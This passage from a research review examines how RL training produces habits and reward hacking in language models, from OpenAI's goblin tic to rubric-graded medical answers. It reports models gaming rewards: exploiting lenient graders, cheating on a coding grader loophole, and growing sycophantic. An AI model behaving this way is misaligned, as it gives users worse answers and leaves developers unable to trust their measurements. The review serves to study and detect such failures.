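The range of emotion also narrowed. The share of sentences expressing conflict fell from about 47% in the base model to 7.5% after RLVR, compared with 20% in the human text. The share of neutral sentences rose from 13% to 45%, well above the 29% in the human text.

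The largest fall in stylistic variation came between the base model and SFT, but the prompt also changed at that point. The base model received only the beginning of the story, while the others received an instruction in a chat format. The change from SFT to DPO is easier to interpret. Variation among five continuations of the same opening was 83% of the base model's level after SFT and about 40% after DPO. RLVR changed little, although the paper describes narrowing at every stage. Li and colleagues don't claim to know whether the preference labels, the answers or the training method caused the narrowing, and they didn't ask readers whether the flatter stories were worse.

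### Growth within a stage

Comparing the DPO and final checkpoints shows a feature's net change during the last stage of RL. For OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose by almost 12 points, while variation in fiction hardly changed in the larger model. But that rise could have been a jump in the first few steps, a steady climb, or a climb to a higher peak followed by a decline, as happened with answer length in one of AlpacaFarm's runs. Without reward scores from the same run, researchers also can't tell whether a feature grew before or after quality stopped improving.

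Blank and colleagues came closer to measuring a growth curve by training separate models on different numbers of preference pairs. Sycophancy rose smoothly with the amount of data, and it took at least 75,000 pairs to reach the level of the official DPO model. But each point on the curve comes from the end of a complete run, so the curve doesn't show how sycophancy grew during any one run. Researchers would need frequent checkpoints from a single run to find when the growth began. To test whether a judge caused it, they would also need a second run with only the judge changed.

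## Goblins and gremlins in the GPT-5 models

Outsiders rarely learn how a commercial model picked up a habit during training, but OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) partly explains why GPT-5 models kept mentioning goblins. OpenAI attributes the habit to a reward meant to encourage a playful style in one optional ChatGPT setting. The habit then appeared in answers where that reward had never applied, and it lasted through several generations of models.

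In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

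It is hard to say whether it should have, because OpenAI gives no absolute rates. A rise of 175% could take a word from 4 answers in 100,000 to 11, or from 4 in 100 to 11. OpenAI also made the comparison with earlier ChatGPT answers, which may have had too many goblins or too few. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of the subject, recommends comparing a model's prose with other writing for similar purposes and audiences.

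### Tracing the habit to a reward

GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase, and this time OpenAI broke the mentions down by personality, a setting that changes ChatGPT's style. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions. Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses. That difference is probably too large to be explained by conversation topics alone, though people who chose Nerdy may have talked more about fantasy games.

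The personality's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message, was part of the explanation. It described the model as "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and included an instruction to undercut pretension with playful language. Such a prompt could lead the model to mention goblins even if training didn't reward it for doing so. But mentions had been rising from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training had amplified the habit.

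Researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to help compare answers sampled during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

Comparing answers to the same task rules out the possibility that goblins merely appeared on tasks where every answer scored well. However, the 76.2% figure counts datasets and doesn't measure the size of the bonus. A dataset with a tiny average advantage counts as much as one with a huge advantage, although the two would produce very different growth.

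Answers to the same task can also differ in more than one word. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem with bold text by removing the formatting and scoring the same answer again. The equivalent test here would replace each "goblin" with a plain word, but OpenAI doesn't describe one. The word would become more common whether the reward favored the word itself or the playfulness of the whole answer. But if it favored playfulness, a model trained not to mention goblins could start overusing another word instead.

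OpenAI also doesn't say why the model produced goblins rather than wizards in the first place, and it acknowledges that the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post written before OpenAI's explanation, collected several guesses. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that a few raters had liked goblin imagery and that training had overemphasized their feedback. Another guess was that heavy training on code had taught the model the slang that programmers use for mysterious bugs. OpenAI's finding is closer to Alexander's guess, though it concerns a reward signal and doesn't mention raters.

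### Spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt. To see whether the habit spread to other answers, researchers tracked mentions of goblins and gremlins with and without that prompt during training. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

That result fits the arithmetic of rare features. If training adds the same amount to a rare word's log-odds everywhere, its rate grows by about the same factor everywhere. A gain of 1.6, for example, would raise a rate of 1% to about 4.8% and a rate of 0.01% to about 0.05%. Both rates grow about fivefold, but a reader would be much less likely to notice the second increase.

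The growth in ChatGPT itself was far less even. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* gives figures from OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2. Goblin mentions rose by 3,881% (about 40-fold) under the Nerdy personality, 737% under Quirky, 265% under Friendly and 64% under the default. They fell under Efficient and Professional.

These figures suggest that much less of the habit reached ordinary users than "nearly the same proportion" might imply. They don't necessarily contradict the training data, because the two released models they compare may differ in many stages of training, and the people using each personality may have asked for different things. The increases were largest for personalities with playful or informal-sounding names, so the habit may have spread most easily to prompts that resembled Nerdy's.

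OpenAI infers that the wider habit came from Nerdy training. The evidence is suggestive, but another reward or dataset could have promoted creature words under both conditions. OpenAI doesn't report a second run without the Nerdy reward, which would test the inference directly.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment on how a goblin habit spreads. They had a small Qwen model answer ordinary user questions and mention goblins in every answer. They then fine-tuned small Qwen and Llama models on these answers, using a different fixed system prompt for each version. Because this was supervised imitation rather than reinforcement learning, the experiment can't show how a reward creates a habit.

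Some training prompts confined the habit much better than others. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", the Llama model mentioned goblins in 60.1% of its answers under that prompt and 50.5% under other prompts, which included a noir detective persona and an instruction never to talk about goblins. When the training prompt was the first line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit hardly spread, and the rate under that prompt was 61.9 percentage points higher than the average under other prompts.

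Zhao and colleagues propose that habits spread when the training prompt puts the model in a state close to its default persona, the way it behaves without a system prompt. They measured closeness by comparing the model's internal activity under each prompt. Habits learned under more distant prompts tended to spread less. Across four behaviors, the average correlation between distance and confinement was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

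On its own, this result makes OpenAI's explanation less likely, since a habit learned under a playful prompt should have appeared only under that prompt. But earlier training can change how much a habit spreads to other prompts. The researchers trained some models on goblin answers twice, first with no system prompt and then under one of three specific prompts.

| Goblin training | Mentions under the specific prompt | Mentions under other prompts |
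|---|---|---|
| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Specific prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Both, in that order | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Much of the 68.0% was already present after the first stage. The second stage still added more than 21 points under prompts it hadn't used, while the same training on a fresh model left the rate under those prompts at 0.4%. If large models behave similarly, a Nerdy reward would spread goblins more easily once the model already used them in ordinary answers.

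Reinforcement learning can also carry a habit across prompts. Zhao and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on coding problems with a loophole in the grader, under a prompt that described the model as an expert programmer. After training, the model cheated on 49.8% of problems under that prompt and on 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to. The effects of the Nerdy reward might have spread less, because a playful mentor may be further from the default persona than an expert programmer is.

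### From one generation to the next

GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI left Nerdy answers out of the comparison. To explain how a habit can persist and spread, OpenAI describes a feedback loop:

1. A reward favors a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The word becomes more common in rollouts, the answers that the model samples during training.
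4. Developers use some of those rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model trained on these examples produces the word even more readily.

If developers remove the reward during a run, the main pressure for the habit to grow further disappears. But if they reuse the model's answers to train a new model, the new model can pick up the habit without ever receiving the reward. The KL penalty then protects less against the habit, because the new run's starting model already has it.

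Iterative preference optimization also changes the model that each round starts from, but a judge ranks new answers in every round. In OpenAI's loop, a model can pick up the habit through imitation alone.

A model trained to imitate examples that mention goblins 1% of the time will tend to mention them about 1% of the time. Imitation therefore raises the rate only if the reused answers mention goblins more often than the new model otherwise would. Suppose the word "goblin" appears in 5% of Nerdy rollouts and 0.01% of other answers. If developers build an SFT dataset with 2% Nerdy rollouts and leave out the Nerdy prompt, about 0.11% of the examples will contain the word. That is 11 times the ordinary rate, or a gain of 2.4 in log-odds, before any reinforcement learning begins.

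OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's SFT data. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tic words, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. But it doesn't say how many examples contained these words, how many came from Nerdy rollouts, or whether those kept their original prompt. GPT-5.5 had also started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the Nerdy reward itself may still have been active. We can't tell how much of the increase came from reused answers without a version of GPT-5.5 trained on filtered data.

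OpenAI gives no step counts, so the timing within each run is also unclear. The larger rise with GPT-5.4 could reflect faster growth, or it could partly be the late surge that a rare feature usually shows under steady pressure.

### The remedy

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. The drop could have happened without any change to the model, because total mentions would have fallen by about two-thirds if former Nerdy users had started seeing them at the same rate as everyone else.

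OpenAI also removed the reward signal that favored goblins and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5. OpenAI employees noticed its habit of mentioning goblins as soon as they began testing it in Codex, so the company added an instruction to Codex's prompt. Willison (2026) quotes the instruction, which forbids talking about goblins, gremlins, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. According to Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'*, the instruction appeared twice in the prompt, which OpenAI had published on GitHub a few days before it explained the habit.

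The instruction hides the habit without removing it from the model, and OpenAI published a command for users who want the goblins back. OpenAI gives no figures for a model trained after the reward and data changes, so the effect of those changes is unknown. A filter for creature words also leaves the surrounding style in place. Blank and colleagues' experiments give some reason for caution, since removing the examples that seemed most responsible for sycophancy didn't reduce it.

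Zhao and colleagues tried to keep a habit from spreading beyond its training prompt by adding a KL penalty only to answers written without a system prompt, which kept the model's default behavior close to the original. After goblin training under "You are a helpful assistant", the penalty cut the Llama model's goblin mentions under other prompts from 50.5% to 6.1%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly to 64.0%. In the coding experiment, a similar penalty reduced cheating to 0.2% or less under every tested prompt, including the training prompt. Suppressing a behavior under the training prompt is useful when the behavior is cheating, but it could also prevent a model from learning a persona that its developers want.

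### Why ordinary tests missed it

OpenAI contrasts the goblins with bugs that cause a sharp change in an evaluation score or a training metric. A benchmark that checks the final answer gives the same score whether or not the explanation mentions a goblin. A judge that reads one answer at a time may rate the metaphor as charming, because it can't compare that answer with the thousands of others that use the same metaphor. Many tests also use no personality prompt, and the word "goblin" was much rarer without the Nerdy prompt.

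Small tests designed to find the habit could also miss it. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* tested several GPT models by asking for a creature starting with G, a favorite word starting with "g" and ending with "n", and thoughts on fantasy and adventure. Without a system prompt, GPT-5.5 didn't mention goblins in any of its ten answers to each question. The older GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" as its favorite word eight times out of ten. The author initially took the results as evidence that the habit didn't come from RLHF, although the site Arena had already reported creature words in its own GPT traffic, where no instruction suppressed them.

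If a word appears in 1% of answers, a sample of ten will miss it about 90% of the time. Direct questions about creatures also don't test whether a model will mention goblins when it explains a software bug.

Searching many answers for the word works much better, but only once someone suspects that word. *the goblins are the paperclips*, a commentary on the case, argues that people noticed this habit because it involved a single noun. A gradual change in formatting, framing or calibration would be harder to spot. The commentary suggests that rewards affect behavior outside their intended setting far more often than people notice, which is plausible, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often this happens.

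## The point at which more reward stops meaning better answers

The word "goblin" can spread through a model's answers without making them measurably worse. In many runs, though, quality improves along with the proxy reward at first, then falls while the reward keeps rising. Finding the turning point requires scoring many checkpoints for quality, and human ratings are too expensive for that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of people.

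### The rise-and-fall curve

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as a "gold" model, whose score stood in for true quality. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, either with PPO and no KL penalty or by picking the answer the proxy scored highest among n samples.

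Under both methods the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set that policy's average gold score to zero. The gold score R then followed these curves, where log is the natural logarithm:

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Best of n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

A larger α means a faster gain, and a larger β means an earlier decline. Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying different shapes, not by deriving them. They chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold at the very start, where its slope is infinite.

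For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.3, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) ≈ 10.3 and returns to zero at d = exp(α/β) ≈ 28.

| d | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 2.6 |
| 10.3 | 106 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 400 | 2.0 |
| 28 | 786 | 0 |

About halfway to the peak, the policy has 84% of the gain. KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to steps. In a run that followed this example, stopping at half the ideal length would lose only about 16% of the gain, while training for twice the ideal length would lose almost 40%.

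The average curve is much smoother than the results for any one prompt. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score among 10 samples was "A sponge". Among 100 samples, it was a sentence about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. Among 30,000, it was an answer about a pothole, which had a higher gold score than "A sponge".

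### What moved the peak

Larger reward models delayed the decline. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fit every reward model size, while β fell smoothly as the models grew. In the example, lowering β from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak from 10.3 to 20.1 and raises its height from 3.1 to 5.0. For best-of-n sampling, both coefficients changed with size.

More preference data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Repeating the same comparisons didn't help. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* points out that Gao and colleagues gave no explicit law for the amount of data.

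A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one because it was better to begin with. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

The KL penalty worked like early stopping. It made the policy settle at an earlier point on the curve, but didn't raise the gold score at any given distance. The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

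They also calculated the effect of retraining the reward model on fresh labels during the run. Splitting the distance d into k equal rounds would add βd log k to the gold score. In the example, four rounds would raise the score at d = 10.3 from 3.1 to 7.4. The calculation assumes the coefficients stay the same in every round, which they didn't test.

The gold model has its own biases. If it and the proxy both give long answers higher scores, padding raises both scores and looks like an improvement in the experiment. Quality as judged by people might therefore start to fall before the gold score does.

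### Why a feature parts from quality

An imperfect judge doesn't always make quality fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, a judge that adds the same constant to every score and so still ranks all answers correctly. Random error is also fairly harmless. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy reward equals true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, quality rises by a fixed fraction of the rise in the proxy reward, which is one half when the variances are equal.

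Answer quality declines only if the reward model's errors favor the answers the policy is moving toward. Gao and colleagues think this happens mainly because the policy leaves the range of answers on which the reward model was accurate, and they use length as an example. Suppose the true quality of an explanation is 4x − x², where x is its length in hundreds of words. A reward model trained only on answers of about 100 words would learn that each extra hundred words adds 2 points.

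| Length | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 3 | 3 |
| 200 words | 4 | 5 |
| 300 words | 3 | 7 |
| 400 words | 0 | 9 |

Up to 200 words, the policy improves by writing more. Beyond that, the best answers already have enough explanation, but the judge still adds 2 points for every extra hundred words. The covariance between quality and the judge's score is positive among answers of about 100 words, close to zero among those of about 200, and negative among longer ones. The judge's score rises at the same rate throughout, so the reward curve doesn't show that quality has peaked.

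Quality can also fall because of a bad answer that is rare at first. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three answers, whose true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and whose rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The worst answer has a slightly higher reward than the best. Suppose the policy initially gives the worst answer 1% of the time and splits the rest equally between the other two. Under the tilting formula, average acceptability rises from 0.75 to 0.88 at β = 0.03, because the policy now rarely gives the second answer. It then falls to 0.64 at β = 0.005 and 0.40 at β = 0.002, as the worst answer becomes more common.

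*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that this rise and fall occurs with high probability across a wide range of simulated environments and rewards. But in some runs, the true reward never rises. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, the proxy reward favored surface features of the text. It climbed from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero, and answers accumulated more of these features until they hit the token limit. The true reward had no early rise, apparently because answers with more of these features were never better reasoned.

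Lambert distinguishes this problem from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. Here the policy gets better at earning the judge's score, so testing it on new prompts with the same judge would show an improvement. Only a different measure of quality can reveal the decline.

### The same curve in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar curve. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using 92,000 preference pairs. They tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven strengths of the KL constraint. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

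Win rates rose with KL divergence and then fell under all three methods. With a loose constraint, the largest model often did best a quarter of the way through its first pass over the data. It had not yet trained on any pair twice, so memorizing repeated pairs can't explain the decline. Each win rate comes from only 256 posts and has a margin of error of about six points, but the pattern also appeared with a Gemma model and a different dataset.

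Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fit these win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the shape they had used for best-of-n sampling, fit about equally well. The results are therefore better evidence for a peak than for either formula.

The 1-billion-parameter model began to decline almost immediately, while the largest held up better and hardly declined at all under IPO. Gao and colleagues had found that policy size made little difference to the peak. A likely reason for the contrast is that a DPO policy acts as its own reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model.

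Length explained more of the implicit reward in smaller models and under tighter KL constraints. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with limited capacity relies on simple features, though part of any correlation between length and implicit reward comes from summing the reward over tokens. Adding the length penalty of Park and colleagues didn't prevent the decline, so length can't be the only feature that diverged from quality. The penalty also lowered win rates at small KL divergences.

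The DPO loss allows this because it compares only the answers in the preference data and puts little constraint on others. If raters are evenly split between two answers, and the reference model gives both the same probability, then any policy that also gives them equal probability has the lowest possible loss, even if it puts nearly all its probability on a third answer that nobody rated. Neither the loss nor accuracy on preference pairs reliably predicted win rates in the experiments, so developers can't use them to decide when to stop training.

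### Penalties written during training

The same separation appears in a much larger policy. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 200 steps on two tasks, with a different reward model for each. In one, the policy replied to counseling clients, and the reward model predicted which reply psychologists would prefer. In the other, the policy wrote short stories. Separate benchmarks provided the reference scores, which ranged from 1 to 6 for counseling and from 0 to 100 for stories.

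| Training reward | Counseling, best checkpoint | Counseling, step 200 | Stories, best checkpoint | Stories, step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With penalties (Dynalize) | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

When the language model was trained with the reward model alone, its reward score kept rising while its benchmark scores fell. The share of counseling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic". The reward model scored only the final story, but habits also spread to the language model's reasoning. The share of reasoning traces that named r/WritingPrompts, the forum the prompts came from, rose from 1% to 59%.

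The researchers' method, Dynalize, looks for such patterns during training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent answers and their scores, and may write one new penalty for a bad habit that the reward model seems to favor. A second model checks every answer against the current list, and each match subtracts 0.5 from the reward. A penalty leaves the list when the policy no longer triggers it.

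Dynalize can't prevent a habit from starting. "Okay" spread just as it had in the ordinary run until step 47, when a penalty on conversational filler was introduced that gave "Okay, so" as an example. The benchmark scores also ended slightly below their best values, so the method reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it.

GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the benchmarks, which could have favored Dynalize. But two other judges also rated Dynalize's counseling higher, by similar or larger margins. Part of the benefit was stylistic, because one of the five counseling criteria measures whether replies sound natural and avoid repeated phrases. That criterion accounted for about half of the ordinary run's fall from its best score, but scores on the other four fell too.

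Baldo and colleagues also tried to correct the reward model itself by training a new one on the original 30,000 pairs plus about 15,000 that favored replies without the penalized habits. A policy trained on the new model's score alone still improved and then declined. It developed mostly different habits, exploiting biases that the correction had left in place.

### Watching for drift along one dimension

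In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) try to detect when higher reward stops meaning better answers, without using a reference score. Their method, GPRL, uses a reward model that compares answers along three learned dimensions instead of giving one overall score. The training program rescales each dimension so that none dominates just because its numbers are larger.

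A monitor tracks how much of the variation in scores comes from each of three dimensions. If one dimension's share grows, the policy may be exploiting it. The monitor measures drift as the KL divergence between the current shares and the initial ones. When drift reaches 0.2, a controller lowers the weight of the dimension whose share has grown and strengthens the KL penalty. If the three dimensions started with equal shares, drift would reach 0.2 when one of them accounted for about 65% of the variation.

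The researchers trained Llama 3 8B Instruct for five passes over the prompts. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval.

| Reward model | Controller | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 | Pass 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | Off | 45.4% | 48.6% | 47.1% | 43.9% | 39.3% |
| 2 billion parameters | On | 45.6% | 48.9% | 51.1% | 50.8% | 50.2% |
| 8 billion parameters | Off | 49.7% | 55.9% | 52.8% | 51.5% | 47.8% |
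| 8 billion parameters | On | 49.8% | 54.0% | 56.5% | 56.8% | 56.5% |

Both runs without the controller peaked at the second pass and then declined, while the runs with it stayed close to their best scores, so rescaling alone didn't prevent the decline. With the larger reward model, the run without the controller was two points ahead before it fell.

It is less clear that the controller worked as described. Without it, drift at the end of the third pass was 0.11 with the larger reward model and 0.18 with the smaller one, both below the threshold. Unless drift had briefly been higher, the controller should have been idle, yet the win rates already differed by almost four points. Some of that gap may be ordinary variation between runs. The monitor would also miss a bias that affected all three dimensions in similar proportions.

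### A run in which reward and accuracy stayed together

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on math problems, using a 26-billion-parameter judge model that never saw the reference answers. The judge assessed only whether each solution's final answer was correct. The reward for each solution was the judge's probability of "correct", averaged over both orders of the options. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities beforehand to match how often 1,024 answers from other models were right.

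The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps, based on a check of all 25,600 training answers against the reference answers. On a separate set of 500 problems, accuracy rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as the 76.9% from training on the reference answers. Random rewards produced only 72.8%.

Answers also grew from 837 to 1,056 tokens. A biased judge probably didn't cause this, because answers grew almost as much, to 1,049 tokens, when the reward came from the reference answers.

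Calibration may not be the reason this reward never exceeded the policy's accuracy. An ordinary language model of about the same size was also tested as a judge, with the same question and the same adjustment. Its reward was less accurate, at 0.09 to 0.13 below the true rate, but it never exceeded the policy's accuracy either. The policy trained with this judge reached 75.5%, which was within the margin of error of the other judge's policy.

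Both judges evaluated whether the final answer was correct, which a friendly opening or an extra heading doesn't change. The reward models in the counseling and story runs predicted which text people would prefer, so style could raise the score directly. However, giving a judge a narrow question doesn't guarantee that higher reward means better answers, since rewards from rubrics can also diverge from quality.

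The judges were also about 15 times the size of the policy, which may have made them hard to exploit. The run was short too, with about a quarter as many answers as the counseling or story run. Agnihotri and Kapoor used one random seed and only math problems, so they can't tell which of these differences mattered.

The judge was less reliable on harder problems. In a 50-step run on problems the policy usually failed, the judge gave answers an average 0.28 probability of being correct, but only 17% were. The policy didn't learn to exploit this overconfidence during the run. The share of wrong answers the judge accepted stayed at 9–10%, and the policy's answers didn't get longer.

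## Medical and science answers trained on checklists

Many medical questions have no single correct answer for a judge to check. For such questions, developers often use a rubric, which is a checklist of criteria written for one prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, based on a reference answer. During training, another language model, the grader, decided whether each answer from the policy met each criterion. The reward was the weighted share of criteria met:

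reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Suppose a checklist has two essential criteria, one important one and one optional one, for a total weight of 3.0. An answer that meets only the two essential criteria scores 2.0/3.0, or 0.67, and so does an answer that misses one essential criterion but meets everything else.

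Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the grader the whole checklist and asking for one overall score from 1 to 10. That worked somewhat better, and they warned that fixed weights can be brittle. The weighted sum is still the standard form, and *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) uses it to define a rubric reward.

A model can exploit a checklist if the grader gives credit for content that isn't there or the checklist leaves out things that matter, even though specific criteria seem harder to exploit than a general preference score. Two studies from 2026 examined these problems and reached different conclusions about the main cause.

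### A weak grader and a strong one

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science prompts. The checklists came from RubricHub, a public dataset. For each subject, they used GPT-4o-mini as the grader in one run and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in another, keeping all other training settings the same.

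Three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the answers against the same criteria but had no influence on training. Before training, the weak grader agreed with the majority of these three models on 83% of medical verdicts and 76% of science verdicts. The strong grader agreed on 92% in both subjects.

With the weak grader, the training reward rose sharply, but the panel's score soon leveled off. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 25% to 38% by step 250 and was 36% at step 450.

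To see what the policy was learning, the researchers looked at newly credited criteria, those the grader marks as met at one checkpoint but did not mark as met at the previous one, 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel models reject. If the grader newly credits 100 equally weighted criteria and all three panel models reject 39 of them, the rate is 39%. The measure is conservative because a criterion rejected by only one or two panel models doesn't count as exploitation.

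| Grader | Subject | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Strong | Science | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the weak-grader runs, the whole panel rejected most of the newly credited criteria. In medicine, the rejected share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so a larger policy didn't prevent the problem.

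A rising rate doesn't by itself mean that the number of false credits is growing. If a policy gains 60 real credits and 40 false ones, the rate is 40%. If it later gains only 20 real credits and the same 40 false ones, the rate is 67%. Part of the rise may therefore have occurred because the policy had run out of real improvements to make. The growing difference between the training reward and the panel's score is more direct evidence that false credits accumulated.

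The weak grader gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but both made similar kinds of mistakes. In 36% of cases, the grader accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as two symptoms when the criterion asked for three. In 35%, it credited something the answer only implied. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific claim. These proportions hardly changed during training.

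### When quality stopped rising

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. With the weak grader, the score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The researchers say this fall erased a quarter of the gain, but based on the scores in their table, it was about a fifth. With the strong grader, the score reached 31.9% at step 350 and was 31.6% at step 450.

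Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar turning point with the same weak grader and a different policy, Qwen3-8B. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the reference score. In medicine, that score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then declined while the weak grader's score kept rising. In science, it peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell to about 46% by step 600. The late answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every late science answer reached the length limit.

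Their remedy is to leave out a random part of each checklist at every training step, so that no single criterion always earns a reward. Leaving out about half reduced the fall in the science score from 21.5 points to 16.4 but hardly changed the step at which the score peaked.

A panel of frontier models is too expensive for many developers to run at every checkpoint, so Mahmoud and colleagues proposed a stopping signal that needs only the policy itself. They put the checklist in the policy's prompt and sampled ten answers to each question. Then they calculated how probable the policy found those answers with the checklist in its prompt and without it. The self-internalization gap is

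gap = average log-probability per token without the checklist − average log-probability per token with it

Suppose the average is −0.5 with the checklist and −0.8 without it, a gap of −0.3. If training raises the average without the checklist to −0.6, the gap shrinks to −0.1. The closer the gap gets to zero, the more the policy writes as if it had been given the criteria.

When the untrained model had the medical checklist's criteria in its prompt, the panel scored its answers at 75%, about twice the highest score that the weak-grader policy reached without them. The untrained model could already meet most criteria when it knew them, so training mainly had to teach it to anticipate them.

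In all four runs, the gap closely tracked the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak graders, the gap stopped narrowing midway through training, but the training reward did not indicate that training should stop. In the medical runs with three policy sizes, stopping when the gap was smallest would have lost at most 0.13 points on the panel's 100-point scale, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping when the training reward was highest.

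The gap shows when a policy stops learning the checklist, but it doesn't measure what the checklist leaves out. With the strong grader, the gap kept narrowing until the last checkpoint, even though other tests suggested the answers had become worse.

### Better by the checklist and worse without it

Those other tests compared the final medical policy from the strong-grader run with the original model. The three frontier models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the checklist, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it. The table gives their average ratings without the checklist, on a scale from 1 to 7.

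| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the checklists are the cause. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style element, made up 90.2% of the total weight. Criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content made up only 8.6%. Listing what a good answer should include is fairly easy, but nobody can list every way an answer might mislead or go off topic.

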